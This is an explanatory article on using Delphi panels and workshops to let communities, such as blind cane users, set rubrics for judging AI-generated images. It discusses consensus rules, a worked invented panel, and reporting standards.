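# Delphi panels and workshops as ways to ask communities how AI outputs should be judged

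## The Delphi method and the question of who decides what a good AI output is

The Delphi method is a way of questioning a group of people without bringing them together. Each member of the panel answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously, sees a summary of the others' answers, and then answers again. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method around 1950 to get better forecasts from experts. It later became most widely used in medicine, and some researchers who evaluate AI systems now suggest using it to ask a community what it wants AI outputs to be like. The usual alternative is a workshop, a live group discussion with a facilitator, in person or by video.

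Someone might ask an image model for a photo of a guide cane, the mobility aid that a blind or partially sighted person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. If the model returns a brown wooden stick with a crook handle, an engineer who has never used a cane might see nothing wrong. Whether the picture is acceptable depends on the criteria used to judge it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked blind and low-vision people in the UK what makes such a picture acceptable and turned their answers into a checklist. The cane has to be a long stick of about five feet, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. Deformed canes and curved handles fail. Wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes also fail, because participants objected to pictures that confused their cane with things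 that mostly sighted people use.

### From a vague idea to a score

Social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, since nobody can put a ruler against "democracy" or "ideology" either. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, wanted political scientists to keep disputes about what a concept means apart from disputes about how well someone has measured it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their framework to generative AI. It has four levels:

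- The **background concept** is everything people might mean by a term, such as "an appropriate picture of a guide cane".
- The **systematized concept** is an explicit definition that ties the term to things an observer could find in an output.
- The **measurement instrument** is the procedure that produces numbers: annotation guidelines, a classifier, a scoring rule.
- The **measurements** are the scores themselves.

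Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first pick the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then pick a general definition of demeaning text, find it too loose to apply, and go to the research literature for patterns that a reader could identify in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They define a count for each pattern and add up the counts. They start building only after these steps, when they decide who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot to find the ambiguities.

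*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, observes that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from the vague concept to the instrument. Their choices about what the concept means then end up inside the classifier or the annotation guidelines, where people without technical training have trouble finding them. A cane user can argue with a requirement like "the body must have white sections" but not with a classifier's weights. This is the case for involving non-technical people when the concept is defined. They can also help later, as annotators or by checking whether the finished instrument looks reasonable, but by then someone else has decided what it measures.

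The definition also includes the rule for combining the parts. In the demeaning text example, the counts are added up, so a text can be somewhat or very demeaning. In the guide cane checklist, a picture that fails one item fails overall. Johnson and colleagues chose that rule themselves, partly because it was simple to calculate. A cane user might well think that a missing tip matters less than a wooden shaft. A community that supplies the features but has no say in how they are combined has decided only part of the definition.

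A checklist like this one is a **rubric**, a list of scoring criteria that each state one feature an output should have or avoid. People can apply rubrics by hand, but developers want to rerun the same test on every new model, so they increasingly use an **LLM judge**, a language model that receives the output and the rubric and reports whether the output meets each criterion. To judge pictures, the model must accept images as well as text. An LLM judge is cheap and repeatable, but Johnson and colleagues warn that one that learned mostly from Western images may score pictures of other cultures badly. In some pipelines another model also writes the rubric, so nobody from the community has a say at any stage.

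Johnson and colleagues obtained their criteria in hour-long live online workshops. Providers of general-purpose models would have to repeat this for thousands of communities, which the researchers do not think is feasible with their methods. They name the Delphi technique as one of several lighter options, which people can take part in at times they choose. They add that live sessions seemed important for participants' commitment and for bringing out the deeper wishes behind particular criteria, and they leave open how much of this a lighter method could keep.

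### Where Delphi came from and how it works

Delphi's early problems were military. In a RAND study of November 1951, seven experts answered by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States irreparably. One said 167 and another 367, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. When estimates differ this much, an analyst needs a principled way to get from several opinions to one figure. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates the decisive addition, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, to work with Olaf Helmer in 1953. Their first journal account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), gives the purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Dalkey thought the name, after the Greek oracle, somewhat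 misleading.

*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), RAND's current manual, lists four defining features: anonymity, repetition, feedback and a statistical summary. Anonymity keeps a forceful or senior member from steering the others and lets people change their answers without losing face. The panel answers the questionnaire repeatedly, and each pass through the whole panel is called a **round**. Before rating again, panellists see **feedback** on the group's ratings and reasons. The organisers control this feedback, which cuts out much of what Dalkey called noise, the group talk that serves the speakers' own interests and does little for the problem. At the end, a statistic, often the median, represents the group, so the group can have a position without anyone giving in, and every member's answer goes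 into the result.

For a long time the panellists were experts in the ordinary sense, though Helmer already doubted that extreme specialists were the best choice and preferred people with a broad view. In later decades researchers also counted experience as expertise, and put patients and other laypeople on panels, sometimes beside clinicians. A panel of cane users therefore fits existing practice well enough. It also has the limits that Khodyakov and colleagues list, including small panels that are rarely random samples and results that can vary with the members.

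Researchers have changed the method so often that readers can't tell from the word "Delphi" alone what a study involved. The table lists the main variants, and its last column applies each one to the cane.

| Variant | How it works | What it could yield for the guide cane |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Often opens with free questions, so that panellists supply the items, then rate and re-rate them | Criteria in the panellists' own terms, with a rating for each |
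| Modified | Departs from the classic form, for instance by starting from prepared material or adding a meeting | Ratings of a list that someone else drafted, plus whatever the meeting brings up |
| Ranking | Panellists put items in order instead of rating each one on a scale | An order of priority among features |
| Policy | Seeks out opposing views and recruits panellists who hold them | A map of who objects to what, and why |
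| Real-time | Has no rounds; the summary changes as answers arrive, and panellists return as often as they like | Quicker ratings, from people who saw different summaries |

In the best-known modified form of Delphi, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method from health care, 9 to 18 experts give ratings in two rounds, with a moderated in-person discussion in between. A study of that kind is partly a workshop, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when people never meet. ExpertLens, RAND's online platform, is a compromise that uses a moderated discussion board where panellists can stay anonymous and post when it suits them.

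Policy Delphi matters because communities disagree. Participants in the cane workshops could not agree whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, and the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. A policy Delphi would treat this disagreement as a finding. Someone still has to decide what goes into a yes-or-no rubric, though, and most Delphi studies do this with a consensus rule, a threshold at which an item counts as agreed.

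### Estimates have an outside answer and preferences do not

Delphi's reputation rests largely on its accuracy, which can only be judged on questions that have a correct answer. When Dalkey and colleagues tested the method at RAND in 1968, they asked students questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. More often than not, the group's median moved closer to the correct answer after feedback.

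Even before any feedback, the median of a panel's answers can be trusted to do at least as well as half the panel, however the answers are spread. Let T be the true number and M the median. If T is above M, then everyone who answered M or less, which is at least half the panel, is at least as far from T as M is. If T is below M, the same is true of everyone who answered M or more. The median generally does better still when the answers fall on both sides of the truth. The same argument applies to forecasts, except that the true number is only known later. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) describes an experiment in which eight groups of about 20 people made short-range predictions over two rounds. Delphi worked at least as well for these predictions as it had for almanac questions.

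Sackman (1974), a critic inside RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire techniques to replace it.

If a panel of cane users rates from 1 to 9 how important it is that the cane in a picture has white sections, the ratings will have a median, but there is no true value T to compare it with. The argument about the median therefore doesn't apply, and neither does a finding that feedback brings groups closer to the truth. A Delphi panel may still be a good way to learn what cane users want, but the method's record in forecasting isn't evidence for that.

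Dalkey wrote that the question of validity is "much more obscure" for value judgments, since on the prevailing view there is no clear sense in which such judgments are true. Dalkey therefore made a weak assumption, that the group behaves as if it were trying to estimate some correct answer. A company's managers, for example, would hardly accept that any other list of objectives would serve as well as the one they had just drawn up. If the assumption holds, the distribution of individual answers should not be flat or U-shaped, answers should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should arrive at similar judgments.

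Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, tested whether Delphi suits value questions as well as factual ones. Two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, listed and rated the values they thought important to higher education and to the quality of life. The ratings mostly had a single peak, the correlations between groups were high, and answers converged about as much as they do on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits both kinds of question.

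This is weaker support than it sounds, because all the checks are internal. A group with a shared prejudice would pass them, and people who quietly go along with the majority also produce convergence. High correlations between two groups of students from one university are evidence only about those students. The test for a U shape is the most problematic for a community, because two peaks at opposite ends of the scale may mean that two kinds of member want different things, which an evaluator should know. Two years earlier, Dalkey had also noted some evidence that people hardly converge when they say how they personally feel about a question. Perhaps people look for a common answer when asked "what matters in higher education" but not when asked "how do you feel about this". If so, the wording of a question about AI outputs could determine how much agreement a panel appears to reach.

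A single rubric can also contain both kinds of question. Whether someone could walk safely with a deformed cane is close to a matter of fact, and cane users are the experts on it. Whether a picture should avoid anything that looks like a sighted person's walking stick depends on how cane users want others to see them. The evidence on accuracy may carry over, at least roughly, to the first kind of criterion. For the second kind, evaluators need other tests, such as checking whether one panel's rubric matches the verdicts that other members of the community give on pictures the panel never saw. Such a test can't show that a preference is correct, but it can show that the panel and its organisers captured it faithfully, which is all it needs to do.

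### An estimation panel that does not have to agree

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified Delphi method to estimate how much language models raise the risk of cyberattacks. In this method, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts first estimate alone, then discuss the estimates together, then revise them alone. The organisers then combine the revised estimates.

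For example, the researchers might ask how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI model could develop a particular type of malware, given the hardest coding task the model can solve. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. They do this at about five levels of AI capability for each quantity the researchers expect AI to change. A model of one attack scenario can contain tens of such quantities, so the experts do both rounds of estimation asynchronously. Even then, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

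At no point do the experts have to agree. The researchers turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and then run a simulation many times over. In each run they pick one expert at random and take all the values from that person. With N experts, the result for any quantity x is the mixture

p(x) = (1/N) × [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_N(x)],

where pᵢ is the distribution of expert i. Suppose two experts put a probability near 10% and a third puts it near 60%. An average of the best guesses would give about 27%, a figure that none of the three believes. The mixture keeps a large hump at 10% and a smaller one at 60%, and the disagreement shows up as uncertainty in the final risk figure.

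This works because all three are guessing at the same thing. There is a true probability, even if Murray and colleagues have little data so far to check the guesses against, and a spread of beliefs is a sensible way to describe ignorance of it. If two cane users accept red tape and a third rejects it, their disagreement doesn't come from ignorance. An evaluator could give the tape a weight of one third in the score, keep separate rubrics, or leave the tape out. Each option requires a judgment about how much a minority's objection should count, and no later event will show whether the evaluator chose well.

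### Community, depth, legitimacy and buy-in

If preferences can't be judged by accuracy, the two alternatives are depth and legitimacy, and both depend on whom one asks. A **community** here is a group of people whose shared identity or experience gives them knowledge of what is being judged, or a stake in it. Johnson and colleagues use the word for people with a shared cultural identity. They treated participants as experts in their own experience but did not take them to represent everyone who shares it. Most of the participants did not know one another. An organisation with members and elected officers would be a community in a stronger sense, and could speak with more authority.

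**Depth** is how far a method brings out the reasons, values and conditions behind a rating. An evaluator can apply the criterion "No wooden walking sticks" by itself, but knowing the reason for it, that pictures with such sticks erase what is particular to blind people's lives, also helps the evaluator judge pictures that no existing criterion covers. Researchers usually ask for reasons in Delphi questionnaires, but people may not write in a comment box what they would have told a facilitator who asked a second time.

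A result has **legitimacy** if the people affected have good reason to accept it, given who took part, how they took part and what effect their participation had. **Buy-in** is the participants' commitment to the result. It is one sign of legitimacy, but either can exist without the other. For example, ten people may leave a workshop committed to a rubric that thousands of others would reject, or that no developer ever uses.

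The sources disagree about whether Delphi or live discussion produces more buy-in. Dalkey reported that groups accept the results of a Delphi exercise more readily than a consensus from direct discussion, while Johnson and colleagues credit live engagement with fostering buy-in. Dalkey drew on personal experience and that of other practitioners, and Johnson and colleagues ran only workshops, so neither claim comes from comparing the two formats on the same task. Dalkey also remarked that systematic procedures lend the outcome an air of objectivity, which "may or may not be spurious". Some of the acceptance may come from this apparent objectivity, which would make acceptance weak evidence of legitimacy.

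## How a Delphi panel agrees on criteria, with a worked example

A Delphi panel usually produces a list of items with a percentage beside each one. First, the organisers have to choose the panel, write the items and decide how much agreement is enough. They also decide what the panel sees, and anonymity does not limit their influence. Suppose an evaluator wants blind and partially sighted people to settle the criteria for AI-generated pictures of guide canes, this time with a Delphi panel instead of workshops.

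### Choosing the panel and writing the list

Organisers look for people with the right experience, usually through organisations, personal contacts, social media and suggestions from people who have already joined. Khodyakov and colleagues advise them to decide beforehand which differences the panel should cover. For canes, these might be how much a person can see and how long they have used a cane. If the evaluator needs to know what proportion of all cane users hold a view, a survey of a large representative sample works better.

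Organisers often share control over recruitment with other people. Machielsen, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Determining core quality of life outcomes for patients with vulvar cancer*, asked Dutch patients, their partners and health professionals which outcomes matter most after surgery. Health professionals recruited patients during consultations, a patient organisation publicised the study, and patients brought in their partners. Patients had little chance of taking part if their doctor never mentioned the study and they did not follow the organisation. A charity that passes on an invitation to cane users would have similar influence over who takes part.

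In an open first round, the organisers ask something like "What would make you reject a picture of a guide cane?" Many researchers skip this round and draw up a list from earlier studies or interviews. Machielsen and colleagues interviewed 28 people and identified in the transcripts 55 outcomes for patients and 23 for partners.

After an open round, someone has to turn the answers into items that everyone can rate, and this person has more influence over the result than any panellist. For example, panellists might respond to pictures of canes with "No wooden sticks", "It looks like my grandfather's walking stick" and "Why do they always make us old?" An organiser in a hurry might merge all three comments into one item, "The cane should not look like a walking stick". The third comment was partly about the age of the person in the picture, which the merged item leaves out, and panellists can't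 vote for an item that isn't on the list. Merging can also produce an item with two demands, such as "The cane should be long and have white sections". Someone might then rate it 5 because they care a lot about the colour, even if they don't care about the length at all.

Readers of published studies often can't check this step. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, and in 62% of them the researchers did not report how they analysed the open answers. Schifano and Niederberger also cite a finding that longer and more abstract statements lead to more moderate ratings. An organiser who words an item vaguely may therefore unintentionally lower its chance of reaching a high threshold.

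Organisers can limit their own discretion. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend a pilot with a few people similar to the panellists to find unclear items. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, used a Delphi panel to write a checklist for reporting consensus studies. They recorded every wording change, sent panellists a table of the changes, and treated an item as new if its meaning had changed. Panellists could comment on the changes, but the organisers still decided which ones to make. For an open round, organisers could go further by returning the merged list with the original comments, so that people can look for their own point and object if it is missing.

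### Rating, feedback and stopping

In the next round, panellists rate each item, often from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical). The organisers' choice of scale affects how much agreement they find. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold for consensus. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. However, the researchers had counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale, so reaching 75% did not mean the same thing on all three.

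Organisers also decide whether panellists may answer "I don't know". Khodyakov and colleagues advise against this option, because panellists have relevant experience and can revise a guess later. The advice makes sense when specialists are estimating something, but less so when panellists are stating preferences. Someone blind from birth may have no opinion about how well a cane should stand out from its background. If they have to answer, they may pick 5, and the organisers will count it as a lukewarm preference.

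The feedback for the next round usually contains the median and spread of the ratings, a summary of the comments and, in a well-run study, the panellist's own earlier rating. In a mixed panel, a single chart of everyone's ratings hides any split between groups. Machielsen and colleagues showed participants how the other group had rated each outcome that was still open. Panellists then rate the items again, and some change their ratings. Experimenters have tried to separate the reasons for these changes.

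The organisers also decide when to stop. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend fixing the number of rounds in advance, usually at two or three, rather than continuing until the panel agrees. If the rounds continue until there is consensus, people in the minority may change their answers just to finish, and others leave. Khodyakov and colleagues say it is not rare for half the panel or more to drop out of a Delphi study.

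### Rules for deciding that a panel agrees

The commonest consensus rule is **percentage agreement**, which researchers used in 81% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed. The organisers choose which ratings count as agreement and set a threshold. If k of N panellists give one of those ratings, the level of agreement is

100 × k / N,

and the item passes if this number reaches the threshold. Common thresholds in health research are 70%, 75% and 80%, according to *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, the protocol for a Norwegian study whose organisers chose 80%. Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021), in *'More of an art than a science'?*, mention a suggestion that the threshold should depend on the stakes, with unanimity for matters of life and death and 51% for preferences. By that standard, a bare majority could settle a rubric for pictures of canes. The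 evaluator would have trouble defending such a rubric to the other 49%.

In a small panel, each vote changes the percentage agreement by several points. For the panel in *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* (2025), a 70% threshold meant 12 of 16 people in the first round, 8 of 11 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third, so an item actually needed 73% to 75% agreement.

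The **70/15 rule** adds a limit on opposition. An item passes if at least 70% of the panel rate it 7–9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1–3. Some researchers allow exactly 15%, as in *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a protocol that states the rule before any ratings come in. In a panel of 30, both versions allow at most four low ratings, so five people can block an item by rating it 3 or lower.

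The **interquartile range** measures how spread out the middle half of the ratings is. To calculate it, the organisers sort the ratings from lowest to highest and subtract the value a quarter of the way along from the value three quarters of the way along. A small range means that most ratings are close together, but they might all be low, so organisers usually set a condition for the median as well. Drumm and colleagues cite an Australian study on the misuse of codeine painkillers. Its researchers used a six-point scale and required a median above 4, an interquartile range of at most 2, and at least 80% of ratings in the top half of the scale. The interquartile range has a drawback for communities with minorities, because in a panel of 30 the seven lowest ratings could all drop to 1 without changing the range.

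**Kendall's W** is for panels that put items in order instead of rating them. Suppose m panellists rank n items without ties. For each item i, the organisers add up the ranks it received to get Rᵢ, and they call the average of these sums R̄. Then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m² × (n³ − n)].

W is 1 if everyone ranks the items in the same order and 0 if every item has the same rank sum. Suppose 20 people rank three items in the order X, Y, Z and another ten rank them Z, Y, X. The rank sums are 50, 60 and 70, so W = (12 × 200) / (900 × 24), or about 0.11. The people within each group agree perfectly, and W would be 1 for either group alone, but a reader who saw only the combined figure would think the panel had hardly any shared view.

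The choice of consensus rule can decide the result. Khodyakov and colleagues report that the five types of consensus measure their team tried gave results ranging from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. Organisers who choose a rule after seeing the ratings can therefore get more or less the answer they want. It is unclear how many choose the rule in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a 2020 survey of earlier reviews, reports 89% from one review and between 43% and 47% from three others.

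### An invented panel of 30 people

The panel and ratings in this example are invented. Thirty people with sight loss use a scale from 1 to 9 to rate criteria for AI-generated pictures of guide canes. Twenty have some useful sight and ten have none.

Criterion A is "The cane stands out clearly from the background". Eighteen of the 20 panellists with some sight rate it 7–9, as do three of the ten with none. Four panellists rate it 1–3.

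Criterion B is "A written description of the cane comes with the picture". Five of the 20 people with some sight rate it 7–9, as do eight of the ten people with no sight.

| Rule | Criterion A | Criterion B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of the whole panel rate it 7–9 and under 15% rate it 1–3 | Passes (70% and 13%) | Fails (43%) |
| At least 80% of the whole panel rate it 7–9 | Fails (70%) | Fails (43%) |
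| At least 70% of each group rate it 7–9 | Fails (90% and 30%) | Fails (25% and 80%) |
| At least 70% of either group rate it 7–9 | Passes (90% and 30%) | Passes (25% and 80%) |

Criterion A passes the 70/15 rule with nothing to spare. One high rating fewer would sink it, and so would one more low rating. It gets to 70% because the group with some sight makes up two thirds of the panel:

(20/30 × 90%) + (10/30 × 30%) = 70%.

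Schifano and Niederberger warn that unequal group sizes tilt the result towards the larger group. If all 20 people with some sight want a criterion, they need one more person to reach 70%, while all 10 people without sight would need 11 more.

The 15% limit gives the smaller group some protection, since five of the ten could have blocked Criterion A. But the group can't get Criterion B accepted on its own. The evaluator would get a rubric that covers contrast but not written descriptions, even though a picture without one is of little use to someone who can't see it.

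Criterion B is kept only if one group's approval is enough. If both groups must agree, the larger group vetoes it. Averaging the two groups' percentages so that each group counts equally doesn't save it either, because that gives 52.5% for Criterion B and 60% for Criterion A. Criterion B would also do badly in some online voting systems, which reward agreement across groups, because the larger group doesn't support it.

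Machielsen and colleagues used such a rule, with a ten-point scale on which 7–10 counted as very important. After the second round, they kept outcomes that patients had rated very important even if fewer than 70% of the professionals agreed. This added eleven outcomes. Participants in a consensus meeting then discussed the disagreement about these outcomes but did not vote on them, so the professionals could not remove them. The researchers had decided that patients should have the final say on what matters in their own lives, and people who can't see a picture have a similar claim to decide whether it needs a description. The rule works as long as the groups' demands are compatible. If one group insisted on red tape and the other rejected it, no picture could satisfy a rubric that included both verdicts.

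The organisers also decide how to divide the panel into groups. If they had divided this one by age, they might not have noticed the split over Criterion B. Each group also needs enough members. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to compare groups once each has 15 to 20 members, and the organisers of the Norwegian study say that their whole panel of about 20 is too small for meaningful comparisons. In a group of ten, one person changing their mind moves the group's figure by ten percentage points. An evaluator who cares about the smaller group should recruit more of its members than its share of the community suggests.

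Attrition can also change the outcome, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the four people who rated Criterion A 1–3 drop out before the next round and everyone else repeats their rating. The criterion now has 21 high ratings from 26 people, or 81%, and passes even the 80% rule.

### Agreement is not the same as stability

Ratings are **stable** if they hardly change from one round to the next. Drumm and colleagues note that researchers should not confuse stability with consensus. If Criterion B gets 43% twice in a row, the panel has a stable disagreement, and another round is unlikely to resolve it. An item that rises from 55% to 72% has passed a 70% threshold, but it could fall back below it in another round.

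To check stability, organisers compare each person's ratings in two successive rounds. They often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether upward and downward changes balance out, taking the size of each change into account. If ten people moved up two points and ten moved down two points, the ratings would look stable on this test, so it helps to report how many people changed their rating as well. The test can also miss a real shift in a small panel.

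Gattrell and colleagues required at least 80% agreement on an item in two rounds. If an item passed in the first round but fell short in the second, they called the agreement unstable, revised the item and put it to another vote. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, instead removed each item as soon as it had passed once. This keeps later questionnaires short, which helps to retain panellists, but it leaves no evidence about whether the agreement would have lasted. Khodyakov and colleagues object that it also gives up repetition for those items.

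Some items never reach the threshold. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026), which required 85% agreement, kept these items and reported them as areas of divergence. An evaluator could do the same with a rubric by attaching a list of the features on which cane users differ, so that developers know where a single score can't represent everyone.

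### How 272 experts rated the risks of AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panellists were professionals rather than a community judging AI outputs, but the organisers faced the same choices about items, feedback and consensus. They took the risks from an existing classification, so there was no open first round. Panellists first rated the risks in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, with summaries, and could revise their answers. The organisers repeated this in November, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. To save panellists effort, the organisers pre-filled the questionnaire with each person's earlier answers. This may have helped keep people in the study, but it also made it easiest to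 leave answers unchanged, so the ratings may look more settled than they were.

For some questions, panellists used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable various actors are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to be exactly on the median. The paper's methods section gives this share as more than 60%, but a supplementary file gives it as more than 50%. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90% requirement.

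These differences affect how to read the finding that experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. However, a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel chose 5, so these items automatically met, or nearly met, the requirement for the share of ratings at the median. A median of 3 does not guarantee this. If the researchers applied both parts of the rule, some of the pattern is due to arithmetic. If they applied only the 90% part, the pattern is more impressive, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, whereas 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of a median of 3.

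To rate the severity of each risk, each expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. The researchers thought that asking for a single level would hide how uncertain the experts were. They reported the average distribution and did not declare consensus, because they thought the usual thresholds don't suit answers of this kind. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody takes additional measures. An average like this can come from a panel in which everyone says about 20%, or from one in which a fifth are nearly certain and the rest see almost no danger. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply about the catastrophic end of the scale, so the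 average should not be read as a shared view.

They also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but not who ought to be responsible for it.

The wording of a questionnaire can greatly affect a panel's ratings. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI system. Panellists had trouble answering and gave low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant. They noticed the problem because panellists had explained their ratings in writing; without those explanations, the risk would have looked like a low priority.

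### What the reporting standards ask researchers to disclose

Two checklists tell researchers what to disclose about studies of this kind. ACCORD, the checklist by Gattrell and colleagues, has 35 items and is for health research. They wrote it because many published reports did not explain how the researchers had selected panellists, what counted as consensus, how many people had answered each round or what feedback they had received. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide, makes clear that the checklist applies to every consensus method and may also be useful in neighbouring fields such as the social sciences. An evaluator who wanted to compare a Delphi panel with a consensus workshop could therefore report both in the same way. DELPHISTAR, the checklist by Niederberger and colleagues, has 38 items and covers Delphi studies in the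 health and social sciences. It asks researchers to report, among other things:

- whom they counted as an expert, how they found these people, and which perspectives are missing or deliberately left out
- how they developed the questionnaire, which type of Delphi they used, and why they changed it if they did
- how many rounds they held, when they planned to stop, and what the feedback contained
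- how they analysed ratings and comments, how they defined consensus, and whether they compared or weighted groups

Readers of a report on the invented panel could use these items to check whether the organisers had looked at the two groups separately, and so whether they could have missed a result like the one for Criterion B. Neither checklist was written for AI evaluation. ACCORD's makers stress that it gives no advice on how to design a study, so researchers can disclose everything on the list and still have merged the panel's items badly.

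Both teams used Delphi panels to choose their own items. Gattrell and colleagues recruited 72 people, of whom 51 completed the third round, but a steering committee made the final decisions in three two-hour online workshops. Niederberger and colleagues tried to invite 1,072 people who had published Delphi studies. Ninety-one completed the first round and 56 the third. To be accepted, an item needed a rating of 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale from at least 75% of the panel. The panel rejected an item on the anonymity of the experts, which only 49% rated that highly, although anonymity is one of the method's defining features. An item on how researchers deal with refusals and dropouts got 41 votes out of 56, or 73%, one vote short of the threshold. Readers would need to know about refusals and dropouts to notice that a criterion had passed because its opponents had left.

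## Arguments over what is gained and lost without a meeting

People in a workshop hear each other directly, whereas members of a Delphi panel communicate only through the organisers, who shorten their comments and send them back days or weeks later. Defenders of Delphi think this protects people's judgment from group influence, while critics think people lose the help the group could give them. Most of these writers had forecasts or official policy in mind, so their arguments need re-examining when the question is what a community wants.

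### Speaking up, thinking it over and turning up at all

In his chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Murray Turoff lists problems with committees besides the influence of forceful and senior members. Some people wait to see where the majority is heading, and others keep an idea to themselves in case it turns out to be idiotic.

Cane users have no chain of command, but a group of them may include people with more status, such as a charity's spokesperson or someone who has used a cane for forty years. Status may matter more for preferences than for facts. A junior engineer who disagrees about a fact can point to evidence. If a respected member announces that no blind person would want a certain picture, someone who does want it can cite only their own taste, and may feel like a bad member of the community for disagreeing. Anonymity makes it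 easier for that person to say they want the picture.

Turoff doubted, however, that these problems would greatly inhibit a committee of around ten people who had enough time and could trust each other to keep their remarks private. Many community workshops are about that size, so his argument against meetings applies more to large committees than to a small workshop with a good facilitator.

Anonymity also hides facts about panellists that others may need in order to weigh their comments. For example, a request for a written description of the picture carries more weight from someone who can't see it. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, reports that panellists often want to know something about each other and talk through their differences, and that modified Delphi arose for this reason. On RAND's ExpertLens platform, participants typically know each other's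 roles but not their names. Organisers of a cane panel could label each comment with how much its writer can see, although in a small community a few such labels might identify someone.

People who answer in their own time can also think before they answer, but they may not. Sackman, whose criticism of Delphi was the most thorough of its time, timed himself as a panellist in a study for the telephone company Bell Canada. He answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds each, and told the director that he had no confidence in the answers. According to the instructions, the questionnaire would take no more than an hour. This was one man's experience with an unusually long form. Meetings also give people little time, since ten participants who share an hour equally can speak for six minutes each.

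Quick answers may be good enough for some criteria. For example, a cane user is unlikely to need a week to reject a picture of a cane with candy-cane stripes. Extra time is more useful for considering exceptions, such as whether a wooden stick is acceptable in a picture set in 1900, but people will only think about these if the questionnaire is short and asks about them.

A questionnaire also spares people from having to travel or meet at a set time. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in Montréal about how to involve citizens in building AI systems. One participant said monthly meetings with community members would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Video calls remove the travel but still require everyone to be free at the same time.

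Neither meetings nor written questionnaires are more inclusive for every community. A written questionnaire keeps out people who read with difficulty, who know the language only from conversation, or who have no reliable internet connection. Even with a good screen reader, a blind panellist can't use the usual feedback, a chart of the group's ratings, unless the organisers put it into words. Some deaf people would find a live sign-language interpreter easier to follow than a form, while someone who speaks slowly, or through a device, may do much better in writing. Organisers can read the questions out by telephone, but this loses much of Delphi's cost advantage.

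### Questions that nobody gets to ask

Sackman invented an extreme example of a bad questionnaire item: "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" One panellist may think of printed books and answer with the sixteenth century, while another may think of radio and answer with the 1920s, or of computers in every home, which were still to come in 1974. Somebody in a meeting would ask what the phrase meant, but the organisers of a questionnaire can calculate a median without noticing that the panellists answered different questions.

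Panel members can also interpret a preference differently while appearing to agree. Suppose all 30 members of a panel give a 9 to "The cane user should look independent". Some mean that nobody should be holding the person's arm. Others mean that the person should look confident, and a few object to pictures in which a guide dog leads the person. The item passes any consensus rule, and the disagreement emerges only when an LLM judge applies one of these readings, after the panel has finished. A pilot and a comment box would catch some of these cases. Organisers can also ask a follow-up question in the next round, but only about misunderstandings they have spotted.

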